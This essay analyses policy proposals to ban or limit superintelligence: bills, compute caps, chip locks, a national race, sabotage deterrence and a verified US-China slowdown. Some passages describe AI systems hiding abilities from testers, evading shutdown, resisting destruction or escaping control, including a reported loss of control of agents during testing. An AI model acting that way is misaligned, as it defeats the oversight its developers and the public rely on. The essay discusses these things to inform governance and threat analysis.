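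The American definition has the same difficulty. Regulators could establish that a model exceeds people across most domains only by testing it, and by then the banned system would exist. The sponsors plan for this by having the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it finds. That might work for a model that had just met the definition and was still under its developer's control. It would be a poor safeguard against a system that could disempower humanity, the bill's other test, because such a system might hide its abilities or resist destruction. OpenAI's loss of control over its agents in July is a mild example, and Sanders's office says the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

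The British definition avoids counting domains, but inspectors could not safely test whether a system could overcome the state by letting it try. They would have to rely on narrower tests, such as whether it can hack into networks or evade shutdown, and then judge whether those skills would be enough. A system that is strong at hacking might meet the definition while performing far worse than people at most other work.

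ControlAI's answer is to act on warning signs, which regulators can observe earlier. An inspector can find out that a company is using AI to design its next model, or that a model has escaped from a test, without a theory of intelligence. The American sponsors take a similar approach, and the bill's section-by-section summary lists a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. This reply is good for visible practices but weaker for abilities that appear suddenly in training or that a model conceals from its testers.

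Compute thresholds fill part of that gap because a regulator can apply them before a run begins, but they go out of date. If software keeps improving at the rate that Chan and colleagues use, in two years a developer could do with 10²⁵ FLOP what takes about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. The American bill would let the secretary of the new department adjust the threshold every year, but this helps only if the department keeps lowering it while the industry asks for it to be raised.

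The ban on unbounded systems would address the uncertainty most thoroughly, because it would stop any developer who cannot set a limit on a model's abilities in advance. If nobody can yet do that for an advanced model, the rule is in practice a halt on advanced AI. ControlAI presents its aims more narrowly. Miotti says the draft bill it has shared with both parties in Congress would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue for defence and competitiveness. The two positions are compatible only if regulators can tell safe advanced systems from dangerous ones, and ControlAI says that ability is missing.

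### A ban in one country

Critics of the American bill warn that slowing development at home would make the country less competitive. MIRI's estimate of how quickly China would catch up partly supports this objection. In Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, Miotti accepts that a national law does not stop others from building superintelligence elsewhere, and says that only agreements between countries can. The article also reports that ControlAI advised on the American bill.

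Miotti argues for starting with a ban at home because superintelligence would endanger every country, including the one that built it. This argument depends on whether anyone could control superintelligence. If nobody could, a country would gain nothing by building it first, and a ban would at least stop its own companies from causing a disaster. But if a rival could control it, a country that had stopped alone might be at that rival's mercy. Amodei also fears losing control of AI, but he would rather slow development than ban it. Miotti replies that slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction.

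An American ban would have more effect than a ban in most other countries, because American companies hold most of the world's AI compute. It would slow the front-runners immediately, and the sponsors would use any time gained to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and tighten export controls. But controls on American technology would have less effect on China as Huawei and SMIC produced more chips of their own. If the ban passed before any agreement, Washington could also no longer offer to stop in return for China stopping, although it could still threaten to repeal the law.

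Britain has much less computing power to withhold, so the strongest part of its bill is probably the duty to seek a global prohibition. But that duty only requires ministers to try, and neither bill could make another government agree to inspections.

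## Aguirre's proposal to cap compute and build tool AI instead

Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, proposed hard limits on the compute used to train and run AI, which the chips themselves would partly enforce. In March 2025 he published a heavily revised version as *Keep the Future Human*. The proposal leaves developers free to build most other kinds of AI. He also endorses ControlAI's plan, but expects it to need even more political will than his own.

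### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre uses the letters of AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily adapt it to do so. It has strong generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some its training didn't cover. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert but narrow. GPT-4 is general, but he counts it as neither autonomous nor expert.

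Aguirre counts a system as AGI only if it is strong in all three. A system that answered any question as well as an expert would not count, as long as nobody could easily turn it into an agent.

Aguirre argues that AGI would take power from the companies and governments that are pursuing it partly to gain power. He repeats this claim in the subtitle of *Control Inversion*, a later essay listed on the website Keep the Future Human. Like MIRI, he thinks alignment is unsolved. He adds that a capable system could behave well without caring what people want, as some psychopaths do.

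Even an obedient system would gradually take over, because its advice would be good and its owner's rivals would be following similar advice. A chief executive would risk falling behind competitors by overruling it, and would end up approving decisions without understanding them. The system's speed would make this worse. Aguirre asks readers to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster than they do. Rival states would also see an obedient superintelligence as a threat to their existence, and would try to steal or destroy it.

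The point about delegation is the most persuasive, since it does not require any technical failure. Aguirre also relies on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems that he takes to mean a controller needs as many settings as the controlled system has ways to vary. This is weaker support, because owners keep companies within limits without matching everything their employees do. They need to control only the few outcomes they care about. Aguirre admits that the formal results on uncontrollable AI are less thorough than proofs in pure mathematics, and he hopes that some very different design could have provable safety properties.

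He also concedes that AGI at roughly the level of human experts might be manageable, since societies already manage large numbers of clever, independent people. He worries that AGI would not stay at that level, because it could design its own successors. Much of his case against AGI therefore depends on it leading to superintelligence, which the caps are meant to prevent.

### Counting compute and capping it

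Aguirre proposes four measures, beginning with a standard way to count compute. Developers would report any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At first they could submit good-faith estimates every quarter. Later, each output would carry cryptographic proof of the compute totals.

The count covers every computation that could have changed the output, including data preparation and further training. If a small model learned from a larger model's outputs, the larger model's training counts too. Discarded trial models do not count. The count also includes the compute behind anything an AI produced, going back to the last point where a person made a significant change. Read literally, the count for a model built with AI-written code would include the compute of the model that wrote the code. This would slow recursive self-improvement, because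 each generation of models would start with the previous generation's total. But companies could reset the count by having employees edit the code, so regulators would need a strict definition of a significant change.

The second measure is a pair of caps, 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. The training cap is about 48 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, twice its estimate for Grok 4, and a thousand times MIRI's ceiling. No developer had trained a model with that much compute when Aguirre proposed the cap, but on Epoch AI's trend the largest runs would pass it about now. Adopting it today would therefore leave the largest runs little room to grow.

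These caps are much looser than the ones he first proposed. An early version used the letters N and M as placeholders, and a later 2024 revision replaced them with numbers.

| Version | Training cap (FLOP) | Running cap (FLOP per second) | Running cap in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of 2024 | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁶ | about 10 |
| March 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ | about 100,000 |

In 2024 Aguirre wanted to stop AI at about its existing level, because nobody could predict what the next generation would do. He estimated that 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second was enough for a system to process text as fast as a person. His cap on the compute used to run a system would therefore have kept the most general systems near human speed, so that people could follow what they were doing. By 2025 he had concluded that a compute cap would not prevent AGI unless it was very low. He now proposes caps to prevent superintelligence,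 and liability and licensing to regulate AGI.

The new running cap may be too loose even for that. Aguirre cites leaked figures that GPT-4 needed about 560 trillion operations per token (a word or piece of a word), and he estimates that seven tokens a second matches the speed of human thought. On those figures, a system at the 2025 cap could run about 25,000 cooperating copies of GPT-4 at human speed. Copies of GPT-4 would not be dangerous in this way, but he argued in 2024 that many expert-level systems working together at high speed would probably amount to a superintelligence. He treats both caps as starting values, so regulators could lower them.

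### Locks in the chips

Enforcement would rely on a secret key inside each chip that lets the chip sign messages and accept only authorised instructions. Phones already use similar hardware to lock themselves after a theft. A remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, could then control how customers use it.

The governor could check a chip's location by timing its replies, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second cannot have come from more than about 150 kilometres away. The governor could also limit the size of a cluster by listing which other chips each chip may connect to. It could license a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip would stop until the governor renewed its permission. Refusing to renew would work as an off switch, and several governors could share the decision so that no single one controlled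 it.

Aguirre would have the United States begin by asking companies to stop training runs above the cap. It would urge other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift the pause if they refused. This would preserve some of the bargaining power that a permanent American ban would give up. Within about a year, American regulators would require all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP to be registered and clusters faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second to have remote permission to operate. The United States, China and other chip-making countries would then create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips would report directly to the agency and need its permission to keep running.

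Aguirre would require remote permission for clusters of about 1,000 H100s or more, whereas MIRI would register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Aguirre's threshold can be higher because his cap is also higher, since a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need more than 30 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

Older and foreign chips are a bigger problem. Software updates could add some controls to existing chips, but Aguirre thinks lasting security requires new hardware. Smuggled chips might never receive the updates, and Chinese manufacturers would add locks to their own chips only if Beijing required it. He accepts that the plan cannot work unless China and the United States each decide independently that they do not want superintelligence.

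Aguirre also expects complaints about surveillance. The governor would measure how much a chip computes, without access to the data or the models. He concedes that this looks a lot like nationalising computation, but he prefers it to a merger between governments and the leading AI companies.

### Liability and licences

Aguirre wants faster action than the European Union's AI Act, which took about three and a half years to get from proposal to entry into force. His third measure would increase the legal liability of companies that build AGI. Lawmakers would class systems that combine the three properties as abnormally dangerous, much as American law treats explosives. Their developers would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Liability would also be joint and several, so victims could pursue any company involved for the full damages, and the companies would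 divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal charges in the worst cases. Judges could order a company to stop dangerous work.

A developer could return to ordinary liability by proving that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. This gives companies a reason to build systems that are weak, narrow or passive. But a system would also qualify for ordinary liability if it used at most a tenth of the compute allowed by the caps, however capable it was. At the rate of software improvement that Chan and colleagues use, 10²⁶ FLOP would achieve in about 15 months' time what takes 10²⁷ today, so this exemption would soon cover dangerous systems.

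Liability also deters companies only up to the amount they can pay. A disaster could cost far more than any company is worth, and a large enough one might leave no courts to hear the case. Personal penalties help because executives would have something to lose well before the damage reached that scale. Aguirre agrees that liability is unsuited to large-scale risks, and intends his fourth measure, licensing by tier, to address them.

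| What the system is like | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Safety case in some uses |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, with a kill switch nobody can remove |
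| Above either compute cap | Banned | Banned |

The fourth row allows AGI under licence, although Aguirre concludes elsewhere in the essay that "we must not build AGI". The two positions are compatible if nobody can yet give the guarantees, because the row then acts as a ban on deployment until someone can. The row does less to control training. Aguirre warns that it is dangerous to develop a system first and then decide whether it is safe, yet his strictest requirements for AGI come only before deployment. OpenAI's loss of control in July happened during testing, when rules on deployment would not have helped.

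### What tool AI would still deliver

Aguirre calls the systems he would keep "tool AI". In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, these include narrow systems that outperform people, general systems at about human level, and expert "oracles" that only answer questions. People would have to make the important decisions. Any part that acts on its own would need a numerical guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Some guarantees might come from mathematical proof, such as a proof that a person can always shut the program down. So far, engineers can prove such things only for short programs and simple properties.

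Several of AI's successes would fit well under the caps. Aguirre says AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A developer could also use half its compute for general training and half for one specialty, or connect several systems that exchange messages in ordinary language so that people could read them. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth.

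Workers might be better off too. Aguirre cites modelling by Anton Korinek and collaborators in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of jobs, then collapse once it takes over too much. Stopping before that point would keep much of the productivity gain. He still expects many people to lose their jobs over a period of years, and suggests some form of basic income.

Aguirre accepts that his proposal would delay cures for diseases, and he considers this a real loss. He argues that people can always build stronger AI later, while a disaster could be permanent. That is a good argument for humanity as a whole, but not for the people who would die while waiting. How far it justifies their loss depends on how likely a disaster is.

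The caps could rise if developers offered strong safety guarantees, perhaps as strong as proof, and if governments agreed after a discussion that included the wider public. These conditions resemble the two in the Statement on Superintelligence, which Aguirre's institute published seven months later. Aguirre allows that people might one day choose to give up control because they think machines would run the world better, as long as they make that choice with a deep scientific understanding of AI.

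### Unused hardware and a later jump

Capping the compute in each model does not stop companies from making more chips. If the cap ended suddenly, a developer could put years of accumulated hardware into a single training run. This objection, known as hardware overhang, also applies to the slowdown in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. If chip capacity kept pace with the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, the largest possible run after three years would be 125 times the cap, which is the kind of jump between models that Ord warns about.

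The plan would add to the overhang. Aguirre reassures chip makers that tool AI would still need huge amounts of specialised hardware, and his plan lets research continue, so developers would also have better methods to use on that hardware.

The figure of 125 is probably too high, because companies would have less reason to build enormous training clusters that they could not use. Repealing the law would not release all the chips at once, because the locks would still be in them, and the agency could raise the cap gradually. An overhang would be most dangerous if the agreement collapsed and a government removed the locks. A long pause would increase that danger by leaving more hardware to misuse, but it would also give safety researchers more time.

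### Tools that turn into agents

Aguirre admits that keeping the three properties apart is hard. Improving one tends to improve the others, and any very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. In 2024 he noted that a simple wrapper program can turn a language model into an agent. He also estimated a 90% chance that combining known techniques would be enough to raise AI's agency to a high human level.

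Commercial pressure also favors autonomy, because customers will pay more for a system that finishes a job unsupervised. Aguirre's own argument about delegation implies that a company checking every step will lose business to one that does not, whether it is using AGI or a capable tool.

Aguirre suggests that developers could train systems to be bad at planning, or build oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Both would remove something customers want, so developers would probably need legal pressure to adopt them. Strict liability could provide that pressure by making autonomy expensive for every company in a country, which would protect careful developers from less careful domestic rivals.

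Companies could not easily evade the rule by selling a passive model and leaving customers to add the wrapper that lets it act, because a system counts as passive only if it remains largely unable to act even after modest modification. A strict regulator would probably find that today's leading language models fail this test. Developers might therefore be unable to sell a general expert oracle, one of the most useful kinds of tool AI, without facing strict liability until they learned how to keep it passive.

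## A national project to win the race, and deterrence by sabotage

MIRI, ControlAI and Aguirre want to stop or limit the race to superintelligence, but Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that the United States has to win it. He published the 165-page series in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, and launched an AGI investment fund alongside it. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he thought AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027, with superintelligence soon after. Nine months later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang replied in effect that rivals would sabotage any country that tried to win.

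### Aschenbrenner's government project

In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He expects an intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030. He thinks officials will act after a series of shocks, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading AI companies. He calls his main claim descriptive, but he also argues that the project is the only sane option and that starting early would be better than starting late.

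Aschenbrenner imagines that the companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts in a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, so nationalisation would not be necessary. The government might deal with them as the Defense Department deals with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries would form a close alliance, much as Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their nuclear research in the Quebec Agreement. The alliance would offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules.

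He wants the government in charge for three reasons. No private company could keep a determined Chinese intelligence service from stealing its models, no chief executive should have sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and competing companies would struggle to slow down together at a dangerous moment.

The case for winning is mostly military. In the chapter *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it lost 292 soldiers while killing between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks that even nuclear weapons would not protect the country that was behind, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its submarines and missile launchers. He also thinks China could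 catch up, because it can make reasonably good AI chips, has built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and could steal the American companies' methods or finished models.

### Spending a lead on safety

A large enough lead would let the United States slow down when it needed to. Aschenbrenner suggests that the project might delay for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move a large share of its compute to alignment research. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. A two-year lead would leave room for such a delay, but a two-month lead would leave no margin. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on the spread of superintelligence.

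Aschenbrenner dismisses an earlier treaty as fanciful because the reward for cheating would be too large. The nuclear cuts of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that broke a treaty could win before the others caught up.

The small lead is a serious problem for the plan. On MIRI's estimate of how quickly China would catch up, a six-month delay would use up the whole lead. Better security and more compute might widen it, but they take time, and Aschenbrenner expects China to steal the key methods unless security improves very soon. His plan also works only if researchers can solve alignment with some extra months of work. If MIRI is right about how hard alignment is, even two years might not be enough.

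The government would also have to run the project well. Aschenbrenner is not confident that it would, and says that hardly anyone has worked out how to organise it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out four priorities and seven safety features for a project under direct American control. Washington also may not act as he expects. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and notes that the United States has loosened export controls although he expected it to tighten security.

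Finally, the plan gives other countries a reason to attack. Aschenbrenner himself writes that every country would be tempted to disable its enemies' computing clusters before someone pulled irreversibly ahead, and he wants the government to protect American data centres from sabotage and attack. But he would make China an offer only after the outcome was clear, so China's reason to attack would be strongest before it received any offer.

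### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build their plan around this danger. They argue that anyone who proposes racing to a monopoly on superintelligence assumes that rivals will accept permanent inferiority, or a risk of extinction, without trying to prevent it. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance, and they expect the threat of sabotage to deter such bids. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

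A rival that built a superintelligence could dominate other states if it kept control of the system, which might kill everyone if it did not. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research.

States would have a range of ways to interfere, and would normally start with the mildest.

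| Step | What a state might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Learn what the rival is building and where |
| Covert sabotage | Use insiders or hackers to tamper with training, so that the model turns out badly |
| Overt cyberattack | Disable a data centre's cooling or its power supply |
| Physical attack | Strike the data centre itself |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI |

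Barnett and Scher, who call their version of this standoff Threat of Sabotage, list precedents from nuclear history: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's bomb programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These examples show that states will sabotage rivals' nuclear programmes, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments should tell each other what they would do at each step, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a wider conflict. They should develop better cyberweapons for disabling AI projects, to reduce the need for missile strikes, and build large data centres far from cities. The threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections, which would help them avoid attacking data centres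 that merely serve ordinary customers. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections by examining a site's code and reporting only whether it complied, to protect the owner's secrets.

### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence works poorly against terrorists, who may have little to lose, so the second part of the strategy is to keep dangerous AI away from them. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track material for nuclear weapons, vet buyers, and use features built into the chips to confirm their location. Developers would protect model weights from theft and train models to refuse requests for help with mass-casualty weapons.

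The third part is competitiveness. The United States relies on Taiwan for its most advanced chips, so Hendrycks and colleagues want it to make more of them at home. They also want its armed forces to adopt AI and its companies to use AI to strengthen the economy. Under this plan, a country could compete hard in using AI as long as it did not seek a monopoly on superintelligence. But the same chips can serve both purposes, so a rival that saw a huge American data centre under construction might reasonably fear that it was meant for winning that monopoly.

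### The logic as a game

We can model the race to superintelligence as a game in which two states each choose to race or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If one races alone and succeeds, it gains W and the other loses L. If both race, each risks war and loss of control but avoids falling behind. The game can then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice for each state whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. A study described in a RAND newsletter found that the race to AGI could take this form, but that Washington and Beijing could also decide that the risks outweigh the advantage of being first. In that case W is small or negative, and neither state needs to be threatened into holding back.

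Now suppose that a state can sabotage a rival that races. The attempt works with probability q. It costs the racer C if it succeeds, and it costs the attacker k, mainly through the risk of retaliation. Two conditions must hold:

- The threat is believable only if attacking is better for the attacker than doing nothing, which requires qL > k.
- The threat deters only if racing is worse than holding back, which requires qC > (1 − q)W. This is the same as q > W/(W + C).

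The second condition is hard to meet when the prize is large. If W is 10, the required chance of successful sabotage depends on C as follows.

| Cost to the racer of being sabotaged (C) | Chance of success needed to deter (q) |
|---|---|
| 0 | certainty |
| 2 | above 83% |
| 10 | above 50% |
| 40 | above 20% |

These numbers are only illustrative. Aschenbrenner thinks the winner could dominate everyone else, which would make both W and L very large. A large L makes it more believable that a threatened state would attack, but a large W makes the racer harder to deter. If W rose to 100 while C stayed at 40, sabotage would need to work more than 71% of the time to deter the racer.

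A state can stop a project only if it can see the project, reach it and act in time. Secrecy, well-defended sites and sudden breakthroughs therefore reduce q. Unclear red lines create a separate risk that a state will be attacked even if it holds back. If the probability of such an attack is f, holding back is better only if (q − f)C > (1 − q)W. With W at 10, C at 40 and q at 30%, deterrence fails once the chance of a mistaken attack reaches 12.5%. Vague threats can therefore weaken deterrence even when they are frightening, because deterrence depends on how much safer a state becomes by holding back.

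If a rival is strengthening its defences, q falls every month, so a state that expects to attack eventually has a reason to attack early. The measures Hendrycks and colleagues propose are largely meant to remove that reason by keeping projects visible and open to attack for longer.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was the first detailed criticism from RAND, published in March 2025, within days of the strategy's release. One of its arguments is that halting an AI programme leaves a country about as badly off as having it sabotaged, because it loses the programme either way. This is the first row of the table above. If sabotage leaves a racing country no worse off than holding back, any chance of success makes racing worthwhile, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium (a situation that neither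 side would gain by leaving).

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a country determined to race. The country would have to spend heavily on defences, leaving less for research. Threats aimed specifically at an intelligence recursion might also push the country towards slower and less dangerous methods. In practice, they do not expect any state to keep racing regardless of the consequences once it anticipated a strong response.

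In the game's terms, they are saying that defences reduce W and that the higher steps of escalation increase C. Both points are plausible, but the higher steps also increase k, because a country that bombs a nuclear power's data centre has to expect retaliation. A government would therefore be most reluctant to carry out the penalties that would deter best.

### Reachable targets

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates another of the RAND objections, which is that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

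Hendrycks and Khoja think that frontier projects are much more exposed than this suggests. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat to build underground easily, security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. An attacker could also concentrate on the few sites large enough for a leading project, or use an insider to damage one crucial training run. This reply seems right for now, at least about covert sabotage and cyberattacks. It is less convincing about the supply chain, because a blockade would stop new chips from arriving but leave a rival with the ones it has.

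*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage of AI projects increasingly infeasible. Deterrence would then depend on threats of missile attack and be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that thorough defences would take a long time to build and would put a country at a competitive disadvantage. They add that building them anyway while refusing to negotiate would give rivals good evidence of the country's intentions.

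But that evidence would be ambiguous, because companies have innocent reasons to improve their security. The nonproliferation part of the strategy requires them to keep terrorists and thieves out, and many of the same measures would keep out a foreign intelligence service. A government would have to decide whether a rival was protecting its models from criminals or preparing to race.

### Red lines and time to react

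Mazarr also says there is no obvious threshold at which a state should attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war. In the 2025 commentary, he and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would scrutinise the other with near paranoia.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence does not need a precise one. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Talks could make the red lines clearer over time, and early, limited sabotage would warn a rival that it had crossed one.

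The comparison with the power grid is weak. Everyone can tell when a country's electricity fails, but the move from AI-assisted to fully autonomous research happens gradually inside a company, with no agreed sign that it has begun. A foreign government would know less about it than the company's own managers. Inspectors with access to the site could help a good deal, for example by checking how often people review the work, but the red line would then depend on an agreement to allow inspections.

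Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. They reply that most projections give months or years. The rough 17-month estimate by Chan and colleagues supports them, but even 17 months might not be enough if the first signs were unclear and officials argued about them for half that time. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion might prove too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, and say that the same inspections could then enforce an earlier one.

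### Whether the danger comes from MAIM or from the race

Hendrycks and Khoja think many of these complaints are really about the race. In their view, poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make states nervous even without MAIM, and a weak AI power such as Russia might prefer a preventive war to losing the race permanently. MAIM would give governments a more orderly way to act on these fears. They also reject the charge from Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", because they regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression.

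This is persuasive only if states would resort to sabotage without the doctrine. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, along with Abecassis, doubt that they would, arguing that governments may not have the foresight to take aggressive measures against a rival that is racing ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. But although such preparation is routine, ordering an attack on a nuclear power is not. If leaders are less alarmed than Hendrycks and Khoja suppose, a public doctrine of sabotage could create some of the danger it is meant to manage.

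### What MAIM offers on alignment

MAIM addresses loss of control by discouraging the activity most likely to cause it, an intelligence recursion run in haste with little human oversight, but it is not a method of alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues leave open the possibility that people will one day choose to attempt a recursion, but only in a controlled setting, with long preparation and without intense competition. The threat of sabotage provides no way to judge when the preparation is sufficient. Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to get through "some years" until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement, so moving beyond it depends on a later agreement.

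MAIM is nearly the reverse of Aschenbrenner's approach. He would have one country pull ahead and use part of its lead to work on safety, while under MAIM a country that pulled far ahead would become a target. If deterrence held, everyone would have more time, because each side would slow the other down. But no side would have to use that time for alignment, and sabotage could make some projects less safe. For example, if a foreign agency secretly corrupted a developer's training data, the developer would understand its own model even less than developers usually do.

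Deterrence also does nothing about accidents in projects that stay below the red line. For example, no rival state would have had a reason to sabotage the tests in which OpenAI lost control of its agents in July 2026.

### Resilience as an alternative

Since the 2025 exchange, researchers at RAND have gone from criticising MAIM to proposing replacements. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. He thinks the greater danger is a series of separate harms, such as engineered pathogens, attacks on infrastructure and AI systems that escape control.

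Under his proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would watch the other closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, the United States would protect itself by dispersing and hardening its AI infrastructure, improving its cybersecurity and preparing society to keep functioning during disruption. He argues that Hendrycks and colleagues have the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In his view, peace held because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, so stability comes from making a first strike useless.

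Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want to make the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, which they hope would deter conflict without disrupting the country's technological progress.

Resilience looks better than MAIM if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, because a state that can absorb each shock has little reason to start a war. It looks much worse if one project could leap ahead within months, because well-protected data centres would shelter that project too, and a promise not to attack would mean little to a government that believed it was about to lose everything. Mazarr allows for this possibility and says his strategy has "shock absorbers", but these are mostly assurances, intelligence gathering and a small enough gap between the two countries,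 and a rapid intelligence explosion would strain all of them.

The two approaches also interfere with each other. Hardening and dispersing AI infrastructure is the central safety measure in Resilient Equilibrium, but under MAIM it is a warning sign that a country may be preparing to race. If Washington followed Mazarr's advice while Beijing thought in terms of MAIM, Beijing could decide to act early, before it lost the chance to stop an American project. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would deliberately keep chips vulnerable by placing each side's chips where that side would lose them if the deal collapsed, an arrangement the group calls mutually assured compute destruction.

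## AI 2040's Plan A: a verified US-China slowdown

Plan A is a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together while inspecting each other's data centres. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026, with the subtitle "The least bad plan we currently know of", as a 90-page story with supplements on topics such as verification and economics. In the story, the two countries reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and researchers use the extra decade to work out how to build it safely.

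### Scenario scrutiny

Plan A is written as a story because of a test called scenario scrutiny, which its six authors believe most AI policy proposals would fail. The test is to write a detailed and plausible story in which governments adopt a proposal and it succeeds. If part of the story is hard to write, the proposal is probably weaker there than it looked, or has side effects its supporters missed. The authors write in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) that they often had to give up ideas they liked because the ideas contradicted another part of the plan.

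The authors assume that the American government makes good choices, so the story is not evidence that Washington would want the deal. They do try to predict how China and other countries would respond, including by cheating. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026), a guide to the plan and its supplements, reports that five of the authors put the chance of Plan A happening at between 3% and 15%.

Krier, a policy specialist who once worked for the British government, says such stories blur prediction with recommendation, and that their detail creates a false sense of coherence. The authors wish they had kept the two further apart, and they wrote a supplement listing their assumptions. Krier is also right that detail can mislead, because a consistent story can still rest on a bad forecast. By the authors' own count, events have moved about 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted.

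### The deal and the search for chips

In the story, the American president proposes the deal in 2029, and China accepts. China is behind in the race, and it worries about unemployment, rogue AI and what the United States might do with a superintelligence. Neither government trusts the other, so they begin with steps that are crude but easy to check.

Under Plan A, big owners of AI chips and their suppliers publicly declare their purchases and sales. Hamamoto reports that the declarations start with companies that have bought chips equivalent to more than 10,000 H100s, which cost about $100 million. Within a year they cover every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100s. Analysts from many countries compare the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other. The authors expect these records to leave about 1% of chip sales untraced, mainly because some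 smugglers kept no records and some owners had retired their chips. They expect satellite images to reveal about half of the missing chips. Governments offer money and amnesty to people who report the rest.

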